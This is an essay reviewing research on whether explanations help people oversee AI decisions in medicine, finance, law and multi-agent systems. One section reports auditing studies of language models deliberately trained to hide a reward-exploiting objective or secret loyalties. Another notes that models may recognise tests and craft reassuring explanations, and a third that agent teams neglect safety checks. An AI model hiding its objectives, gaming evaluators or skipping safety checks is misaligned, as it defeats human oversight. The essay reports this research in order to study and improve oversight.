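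*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered more.

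One of those experiments shows why this might be. When identifying birds from photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. If so, experts will find it hardest to catch mistakes made by systems that outperform them, which are the systems organisations most want to use.

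### Newer trials with language models

Language models can explain themselves in ordinary prose, which experts might find easier to judge than a heatmap. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 American radiologists, using GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided, while the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

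The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided group and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

The study's figures give limited support to that conclusion. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and the plain version 30.6% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), so the step-by-step group received better advice. That group still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 had got right in every format or wrong in every format.

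The list of five diagnoses did more harm. Although it resembles the way doctors reason, radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a long list looks complete and so discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. GPT-4 alone outperformed all four groups.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, seeing a model's reasoning also did little to protect doctors from its bad advice. Physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases first alone, then after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the model's answer was biased, their second answers often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect.

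Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people online to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time, and measured separately how often they accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice. Written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change small enough to be chance. Accuracy therefore improved, much as in the worked example, although people did not get measurably better at spotting errors. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% its members would have reached by accepting all the system's advice.

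A larger body of evidence is somewhat more favorable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, with plans to update the results as new studies appear. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

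This differs from their earlier analysis, but it does not show that explanations help people catch errors. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They also report the link only for gains over people working alone, which people could make just by agreeing more often with a good system. The newer evidence makes it more plausible that explanations improve decisions, but the case that they help people catch errors is about as weak as it was in 2023.

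### Whether better explanations would help

Defenders of explanation reply that most studies have tested poor explanations on people with little training and no expertise. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, argues that explanations often fail because they do not fit how experts reason or work. Experts find them too technical or irrelevant and ignore them. Simkute recommends ongoing training, collaboration between experts and developers, and designs suited to the level of risk and time pressure.

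The objection about lay participants has some support, because people recruited through crowdworking sites benefited less from AI than other participants did in the 2026 meta-analysis. But studies of professionals are not clearly more favourable to explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals, of which 13 tested how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In one of these, explanations still helped experts, but not non-experts, when the system was uncertain.

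The quality of the explanation seems to matter too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not significant. A heatmap shows which parts of a scan influenced the prediction but not which features the model detected there, so the surgeon has to guess.

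*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an AI system that explained its predictions in the terms skin specialists use. The system named the features of a mole that suggested cancer and marked where they were. The accuracy of 76 dermatologists, averaged over cancerous and harmless moles, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanations added. The complaints about lay participants and poor explanations don't apply to this study, but the gain was modest and uneven. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They saw the explanations in a second round with the same images, so some of the improvement may have come from having seen the moles before.

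Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's ordinary suggestions, and half received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether the course reduced the harm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work in which doctors may have gained more from language models after training or when they worked with them collaboratively.

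To answer the defenders fully, researchers would need to recruit practising experts, train them on the system and give them explanations in their own terms. A comparison group would see the same advice without the explanations. The researchers would plant errors at a realistic rate and score separately how often the experts accepted right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. None of these trials did all of this, and many developers do not test explanations on users. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside scans and found none that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' decisions.

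### Giving experts something to check

An expert may gain more from evidence about the case than from an account of the model's reasoning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources reduced over-reliance, as did visible inconsistencies in a wrong explanation. A reader who opens a source can check whether it supports the answer, instead of having only the model's argument to judge by.

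Warnings have been less useful. The same review describes a test in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated quantities in images. The researchers tried a standing disclaimer, highlighted the words the model was unsure of, and had the model imply its answer rather than state it. Each method reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but people generally did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Some became more confident after making a poor choice.

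Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most when they can easily check its output. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found growths in 54.8% of patients when software marked possible ones, compared with 40.4% without it. A doctor can look at the marked spot and decide whether it is a growth without knowing anything about how the software works.

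Checking a diagnosis of a complicated illness takes almost as much reasoning as making one. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through such cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from using it, perhaps because they couldn't tell when it was right. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis because the trials weren't designed to test it. It would explain why the simplest kind of explanation, a mark that shows where to look, has some of the best results.

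### Automation bias

People tend to accept what an automated system recommends even when other evidence contradicts it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. This bias is one reason an explanation may not prompt an expert to check the recommendation. The expert may already have decided to agree, and then read the explanation as support.

The clearest demonstration that Sánchez discusses involved 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Even very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The fall might be smaller in practice, where decisions have consequences and few products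 are wrong so often.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to raise an alert. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined images with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided but only 39% with the AI. An explanation of the AI's output could hardly have helped them, because the AI had raised no alert to explain.

People may also take agreement between a system's assessments as proof that its advice is right. The used-car system in Mishra and colleagues' experiment assessed each car once from photographs and once from its specifications. The researchers chose cases so that the final advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When participants could see that the assessments agreed, they accepted right advice more often (80.0% instead of 70.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% instead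 of 37.5%). Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change their behaviour. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

People show this tendency with human advisers too. In one experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Deferring to an adviser with a good record may often be reasonable, and checking is tiring when it almost never finds an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. These findings suggest that a very accurate system working on hard problems will get the least effective scrutiny.

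### Losing the skill to check

An expert who rejects a system's advice needs a better answer to replace it. In the worked example, experts who rejected five errors got three of those cases right. If their accuracy fell from 60% to 40%, they would get only two right, however good the explanations were. Bainbridge's warning that automation erodes operators' skills therefore applies to everyone whose job is to review an AI system's decisions.

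Direct evidence of this erosion is still scarce. Sánchez's search found only one relevant study, from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. It compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI before and after their centres began to use AI routinely. The doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If a loss of skill or attention caused the drop, that loss appeared within three months.

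The result may have other causes, since the study was not randomised and the patients or the time of year may have differed between the two periods. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would recover with practice. Still, a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI system's errors has good reason to measure how well they work without it. Sánchez proposes testing this regularly and recording how often clinicians overrule the system. Sánchez also favours having clinicians form their own view before they see the system's, which would give them practice and something to compare with the advice.

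### Auditors in search of a planted flaw

Unlike a doctor reading an alert, researchers who study AI models have days instead of minutes, can alter the model, and start by suspecting that something is wrong. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether such researchers could find a flaw that its staff had planted in a language model. The staff trained the model on documents about supposed errors in the programs that score models during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it predicted those programs would reward, and to hide this objective.

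Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour.

This evidence for deep access is much better than the evidence for explanations from any of the clinical trials. It is weaker evidence for interpretability tools, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data. A fair test of the tools would have given one team the data without the weights. Four teams and one flaw are also too few to show how often auditors would succeed. These auditors also knew there was probably something to find.

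Later work has used AI agents as the auditors so that researchers can repeat the exercise many times. In 2025, Anthropic gave an agent the same problem, and the agent found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. This rose to 42% when a second agent pooled the findings of many investigations. AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark, contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it does not disclose when asked, such as secret loyalty to a country. Its developers gave an investigating agent different tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour.

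Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. Some tools worked well when the developers tested them separately but did not improve the agent's results. The agent could have a useful clue and not use it, like the clinicians who saw that the biased model was using bone density. Human researchers might do more with the same clues, and stronger agents probably will. But to show that a tool catches errors, a developer has to test it with the people or agents who will use it.

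## Whether understanding one model means understanding the whole infrastructure

The auditors who searched for planted flaws examined one language model at a time, but a hospital or a payments company runs a decision system with many parts. A failure can begin in any of them or in the way they fit together. Even if researchers could explain every output of Epic's sepsis model, an alert might still fail to appear because a laboratory had changed its units, someone had reset the threshold, or an earlier false alarm had muted later alerts.

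The difficulty grows quickly with the number of parts. A system with n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other:

10 components: 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs

100 components: 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 pairs

Predictions also get worse as steps accumulate. If experts predict each of ten independent steps correctly 95% of the time, they predict the whole chain correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

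Real systems can be easier to understand than this. Engineers design many components so that they never affect each other, and a later step may correct an earlier mistake. Experts also do better than 60% if they get the same unusual cases wrong at several steps, because their mistakes then fall on fewer cases. How useful an explanation of one model is therefore depends on how strongly the other parts affect that model.

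### Where the data came from

Data lineage is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. A blood test result may pass through a laboratory machine, a hospital database, a unit conversion and a rule for filling in missing values before it reaches a model. If an error occurs at any of these stages, the model uses the wrong value as if it were correct for the patient.

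The data can also change without any error. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives the example of a celebrity whose diagnosis with a rare condition prompts many more people to see their doctors. A diagnostic model trained before the publicity may then perform worse, although nobody has changed it and any explanation of how it works is as accurate as before.

Engineers track such changes through a set of practices called machine learning operations. They keep old versions of data, code and models, log each change, and set up alerts for when incoming data drifts from the training data. But Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that these records mostly serve engineers and don't show a clinician or loan officer what has changed for them. A complete record also doesn't guarantee that the data is harmless. Balcells Obeso and colleagues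 showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still change how a model behaves.

Lineage is hardest to follow when a system's own decisions shape its later inputs. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 patients with similar readings, of whom 300 would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model correctly puts their risk at 30%, and the hospital issues alerts above 25%. Doctors give early antibiotics, which prevent a third of the cases, so the hospital's records show only 200. A new version trained on those records puts the risk at 20%, and the alerts stop. Doctors then treat such patients later, the rate returns to 30%, and the alerts resume with the next version.

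An expert who fully understood both versions would see the estimate fall from 30% to 20% but could not learn why from either version, because the doctors' actions caused the drop. The engineers could correct for this if they had recorded which patients set off an alert and what treatment those patients then received.

Such a loop can also run through many organisations. When developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote, the training data contains less of the variety in human language. AIhub's *AI is making journalistic language more repetitive and predictable* (2026) explains that researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. No single developer controls the text on the internet, whereas a hospital can at least examine its own records.

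### Advice that changes overnight

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a tool that advises emergency doctors whether to treat a patient with a suspected stroke on site, transfer them to a specialist centre, or monitor them. The doctors have used it for eight months and know when to trust it. Then a software upgrade to the hospital's scanners alters the images, and the supplier retrains the tool on recent cases. Its overall accuracy rises slightly, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and it gives different advice on some borderline cases than it would have given the day before.

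Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't say why a new version of a model gives a different output for the same inputs. The same problem can arise when two hospitals retrain their copies of a model on local data and a doctor who works at both gets conflicting advice about similar patients.

The usual explanation tools don't help much, because a heatmap or a list of important inputs describes only the current version. The doctor needs to know whether the change is an improvement, and a better model can still be worse in particular cases. Gagan Bansal and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2019:

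compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

Suppose the old version is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 930. If the new version fails in 40 of the cases that the old one got right, it still gets 860 of those 900 right, so its compatibility is about 96%. It makes 30 fewer mistakes overall, but 40 of its 70 mistakes are in cases where doctors had good reason to trust the system. Bansal and colleagues found that updates can sharply reduce the accuracy of people and models working together until the people adjust.

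Developers could insist on high compatibility, but this tends to limit how much an update can improve the model. They also need to know the right answers, and doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis. Hatherley also considers tools that explain why two versions treated similar cases differently, though these explanations would only approximate the real change. Another remedy Hatherley considers is a short "update card" with each new version, but this would be impractical for a model that changes every other day and would contain little about any one patient. Until something better exists, Hatherley thinks readable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes work. With a rule list, a doctor could compare the old and new versions line by line.

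People change their advice too, and colleagues may not know why. During the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and unexplained changes to guidance on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But Hatherley notes that human experts can answer questions about their changes of mind, and that a model may affect millions of decisions at once.

Ferrario and Hatherley reject both announcing every update, which would overload users, and announcing none. They would have the supplier track a set of measurements and notify users when these have moved far enough from their values at launch. In its simplest form, the rule is

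notify users if Σ |mᵢ(now) − mᵢ(launch)| > ε

where each mᵢ is one measurement and ε is the threshold. Suppose the stroke tool's accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.91, and the share of patients over 75 whom it would transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38. The total change is 0.09. With a threshold of 0.05, the tool would display a notice that its advice for patients over 75 may have changed.

If the supplier had measured only overall accuracy, the total would have been 0.01 and nobody would have received a notice. Like other limits set in advance, the rule can detect a change only in something people chose to measure. It could also miss an update that restored the tool's original behaviour after doctors had adapted to a different version. Doctors can learn from the notice where to be careful, but not whether the new advice is better.

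A notice would still help establish who knew what. In another part of the example, a junior doctor relies on the tool four days after the update and keeps for monitoring a patient who should have gone to the specialist centre. The supplier can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff at launch, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

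### Agents that behave differently in groups

A group can behave in ways its members do not when they work alone, even if every part stays the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams that ran the same model. A team had a project manager and eight programmers, and one task was to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

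The researchers set two goals that no program could meet together. The program was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and savings, and the teams gave up more safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by about 59 percentage points. With the two weakest models, the gaps were about one and five points.

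This pattern reversed on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or testing a team of its copies on a different task, would not have predicted how the team behaved.

Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to four points, which could be due to chance. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

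An investigator who examined one programmer agent might have found nothing wrong, since developers usually want agents to keep to their assigned tasks. The most reliable remedy was to reorganise the agents without changing the model. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole program and made one agent responsible for meeting it, with authority to change anyone's work. Group chat and mutual review did not reliably help.

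The agents in those teams at least shared a goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that served different people but drew on the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared teams of agents that could message each other with a single coordinator that served everyone. These are the results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

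| Shared resource | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The causes of failure varied. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In some of the clinic scenarios, facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to get such a patient a suitable appointment, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end. Opus 5's agents did better at the clinic when they could share notes but not message each other (81% against 70%).

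A fourth test produced the clearest example of a fault outside the models. Agents placed a group order or booking in which one person had made a special request. In at least 94% of cases, the request was sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent had it in view when it acted in only 47% to 67%. In the rest, the message was still waiting to be read. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs by Opus 5's teams with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The request then succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without the rule. Explaining the model's reasoning would not have revealed the message, because the model had not yet received it.

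Groups of AI agents can produce different results even when the agents' average behaviour is the same. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. When the researchers gave every agent in a group the same number, the agents tended to react alike, and no group completed all eight jobs. When they redistributed the same numbers so that each agent in a group had a different one, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight. Requests to the larger resource hardly changed, from 160 to 158 out of 216, so someone who knew only how often an agent chose each resource could not have predicted the difference in results.

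### The warning from Horvitz and West

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a June 2026 editorial in *Science* that people's understanding of AI is falling behind. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* reports that they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, but do not think people need to understand every parameter. They think partial understanding can help catch risks early.

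The editorial describes three trends. First, AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems, in cycles that can move faster than people can follow. The results remain visible but the mechanisms become harder to explain, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. Second, agents increasingly communicate with each other, and their messages may drift away from human language and ways of reasoning. This would produce interactional opacity, in which the agents' behaviour makes sense within their group but not to outsiders. Third, agents that stay with people for long periods can build detailed models of them, including "latent drivers such as fear, uncertainty, and the need for social belonging", so AI may come to understand people better than they understand AI.

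Horvitz and West propose a response to each trend:

- AI systems that help to develop other systems should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.
- Researchers should study communities of agents and encourage them to communicate in ways that people can understand.
- Because models may recognise a test and give the answers that evaluators expect, developers should add tests that resemble real use to the traditional benchmarks.

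They also warn that people may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". According to a Chinese news report, *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解* (刘, 2026), they think monitoring what AI systems do is not enough. In their view, people must also see how the systems reshape human goals and judgements, and keep the will and ability to question them.

The editorial is an argument, not a study, and the evidence for its three trends is uneven. AI already helps to evaluate AI. Automated interpretability tools, for example, label a model's features. Srinivasan and colleagues used a Claude model to read their agents' transcripts, and Paliskara and colleagues used another to identify fabricated claims but did not check its labels against people's judgements. The drift away from human language has less support. Carter cites the agents that gave up English on Moltbook, where people had registered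 more than 2.5 million agents. But in the Srinivasan and Paliskara studies, failures occurred even though the agents wrote to each other in words that anyone could read.

A system that understands people well enough to predict what will reassure a reviewer could give an explanation that satisfies the reviewer without accurately describing how it reached its decision. The first proposed remedy would then be least dependable with the systems that understand people best, unless people could check the supporting information themselves.

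### Nobody understands an airliner either

A common reply is that people have long depended on things that no individual understands. No one person knows how every part of an airliner works, what moves a market in every case, or everything that happens in a government. Specialists each know a part, designers divide the whole into modules, and written records preserve what individuals forget. On this view, a decision system is understandable enough if the right people can each answer for their part and find each other when something goes wrong.

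The philosopher Eric Schliesser develops a political version of this reply in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026). He recalls Rousseau's point that rulers need bureaucracies because they cannot be everywhere at once. A bureaucracy makes a population easier to see from the centre, but its own procedures are hard to follow, so governments add inspectors, auditors and official records. Courts settle disputes about which records are right, but their procedures are also hard for outsiders to follow. Schliesser thinks managing such ignorance has been a central part of government since the eighteenth century.

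He therefore thinks that large language models make an old problem worse rather than create a new kind of problem. But he thinks they weaken one of the best ways to learn from disasters. After an air crash, investigators read the flight recorder and may reassemble the wreckage to work out what failed. Language models have no equivalent recorder, and investigators may be unable to establish which instructions or internal states caused an unexpected output. D. S. Battistoli, a reader, commented on the post that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy made a decision, but no known auditor could trace how a model's training led to its output.

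This contrast is too strong in one respect. A developer who kept the model, its exact input and its random settings could rerun the decision and change one thing at a time, which no crash investigator can do with a burnt-out engine. Better record-keeping could therefore supply much of what Schliesser finds missing. The records would have to cover messages, data feeds and the versions of every component, because rerunning one model would not recreate the moment when another agent's message was still unprocessed. Even complete records would not explain why training produced a particular behaviour.

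### Stable parts, documented interfaces and time

Divided expertise works best when the parts stay the same long enough for specialists to learn them. Airliner parts change slowly, and mechanics record each replacement. In a system of ten components, engineers who update one have to recheck how it works with the other nine. If each component changes once a month, that makes 90 checks a month, and with a hundred components it makes 9,900. A hospital can reduce this work by postponing updates, but its model may then become outdated as patients and equipment change.

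Specialists can also ignore most pairings if the parts affect each other only through documented interfaces, such as a fixed list of inputs in stated units. If ten components are connected in a single line, specialists have nine connections to check instead of 45 pairs. Stripe's fraud detector fits this description fairly well because one company controls the model and most of what surrounds it. Agents that exchange ordinary text are much harder to check this way, since a message can contain almost anything. Outsiders often lack documents as well. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of only four of 30 leading agents had published formal safety and evaluation documents about them. Berry (2023), in *The Explainability Turn*, argues more broadly that companies and governments combine many systems into infrastructures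 that the public has to trust but cannot verify.

Clear boundaries between modules do not make anyone responsible for the whole. In the sepsis experiment, each programmer agent had a well-defined part, yet the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program. Human organisations fail in the same way, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster as an example. After such failures, institutions learned to give someone the authority to stop a project, much as the designated safety lead could rewrite any agent's code.

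Experts also need time to investigate a system. Crash investigators can take months because the wreckage does not change while they study it, and even the regulators who investigated the Flash Crash had trading records to work from. A supplier may replace an AI model several times in those months. An investigation can still succeed if the supplier has kept the old version, but its findings may not apply to the version now in use.

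The comparison with airliners and governments is most convincing for a system with one owner, who can control updates, demand documents from suppliers and preserve the records. It is much less convincing for agents that belong to thousands of different people and meet in a shared booking system, where nobody designed the group or can appoint a leader for it. The booking system's owner can still set rules for all its users, such as requiring agents to read their messages before committing to an order.

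## When people are owed reasons as well as accurate decisions

Someone turned down by a bank, a benefits office or a parole board may have a complaint even if the decision was accurate, because the institution may owe them reasons. A weather forecast only has to be accurate, so someone who stays home because of a correct storm warning has no complaint if no meteorologist can explain how the model reached it. Whether people are owed reasons is partly a question of values, so two people can agree on how often a system is right and still disagree about whether a court should use it.

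In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman agrees with Alex London that good results can justify opaque methods in medicine. Chesterman thinks legal decisions are different, because a court has to assess the person in front of it rather than predict the likeliest outcome from a large set of other cases.

American courts have been less strict. A Wisconsin judge ruled out probation for a defendant because COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending by a secret method, rated him as high risk. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the score was "not determinative". It also required that whenever courts used the tool in future, they be given a written warning about its secrecy and limited accuracy. This compromise is awkward because the defendant had good reason to want to examine the score if it changed his sentence, and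 the judge did not need it otherwise.

### Causes and reasons

Müller thinks people want reasons from a bank, and reasons differ from causes. "The network's last layer produced a low number" is only a cause, while "You already owe more than you could repay" is a reason, which the applicant can dispute by showing that the debt belongs to someone else. Müller thinks the people who use a system should be able to explain the decisions they base on it, and explain them better when more is at stake, but does not ask for full transparency or for machines to explain themselves.

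Müller also separates kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is "shallow" when the bank could find out why its system refused a customer but the customer cannot. It is "standard" when even the bank's analysts do not know, and "deep" when they could not possibly know. His example of deep opacity is personal data. Nobody can tell what future methods might reveal from medical records, or what someone might learn by combining them with other data, so a patient who agrees to share them cannot give fully informed consent. A duty to disclose can remove only shallow opacity, but a law can also forbid the bank to act on a score it cannot justify.

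The bank could offer the applicant its model's record as a reason, saying that the model is right about 95% of people. For a reliabilist, that is a good reason for the bank to believe the prediction. But the bank could say the same to everyone it refused, and the people it refused by mistake could not use that figure to show that the model was wrong about them.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

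In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people something more specific without describing the model at all. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. In a simple form, a program finds it by solving

minimise Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / sₖ such that the model approves x′

Here x is the list of the applicant's details and x′ is an altered version of it. Each sₖ is the amount by which detail k typically varies among applicants, which puts euros and years on a common scale.

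Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 50 on this formula, with income and debts in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts + 4 × years in current job

An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €8,000 and has held her job for two years scores 60 − 24 + 8 = 44. Any one of three changes would get her the loan. If income typically varies by €10,000, debts by €4,000 and time in a job by three years, their sizes are:

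| Change | Size |
|---|---|
| Earn €3,000 more | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 |
| Owe €2,000 less | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 |
| Stay in the job 18 months longer | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 |

The program would report the first. It could do the same for a neural network, because it only has to try different inputs and see which ones lead to approval. The bank would not have to publish the model, and the applicant would not need training to understand the answer.

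The advice could still mislead her. If she changed employers to get the extra €3,000, her time in the job would fall to zero and her score would drop to 42. The program did not account for this because it treated the inputs as independent. The advice also depends on the scale used to measure changes. If incomes typically varied by only €5,000, the raise would have a size of 0.6, and the program might recommend paying off debt instead. The bank might also retrain the model before she had saved the money.

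### Who gains power from an explanation

Supporters say counterfactuals give people recourse, meaning a way to get a better decision next time. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, grants this but argues that counterfactuals also give the institution power over the people it advises. The applicant can only follow the advice or ignore it, without learning why the bank has this rule or how reliable it is, and somebody else has chosen which change to tell her about.

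Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, focuses mainly on governments, where the consequences can be much worse. If a child-protection agency's model told parents they could keep their child by moving house or giving up alcohol, they would have little choice but to try. When people comply with a model's advice, they also reinforce the patterns it relies on, which makes it harder to reform.

Another of Pamuk's examples is "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. There were reportedly 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. If the department told a student which phrases had led it to revoke her visa, other students would learn to avoid them, whether or not the policy was defensible.

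One reply is that institutions could offer several counterfactuals and let people choose among them. This would reduce the institution's influence but leave its rule unquestioned. A better reply is that Wachter and colleagues also meant counterfactuals to help people contest decisions. If the bank says the applicant would have got the loan with debts of €6,000, and she owes only €5,000, she knows its records are wrong. If it says she would have got the loan as a man, she has evidence of discrimination. So Pamuk goes too far in saying that people cannot scrutinise a counterfactual. They can use one to find a false fact or a forbidden input, but it will not help them much if they object to the whole rule. This limit matters more with a child-protection agency than with a bank, because parents cannot choose another agency but a customer can try another lender.

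Pamuk does not think publishing technical details solves the problem either. Most people cannot interpret the output of an attribution method, and officials often depend on contractors to interpret it, sometimes the same contractors who built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about the model it uses to screen reports of child mistreatment. It released much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. But researchers still disagree about whether the model is biased, and county officials have not publicly defended the choices behind it.

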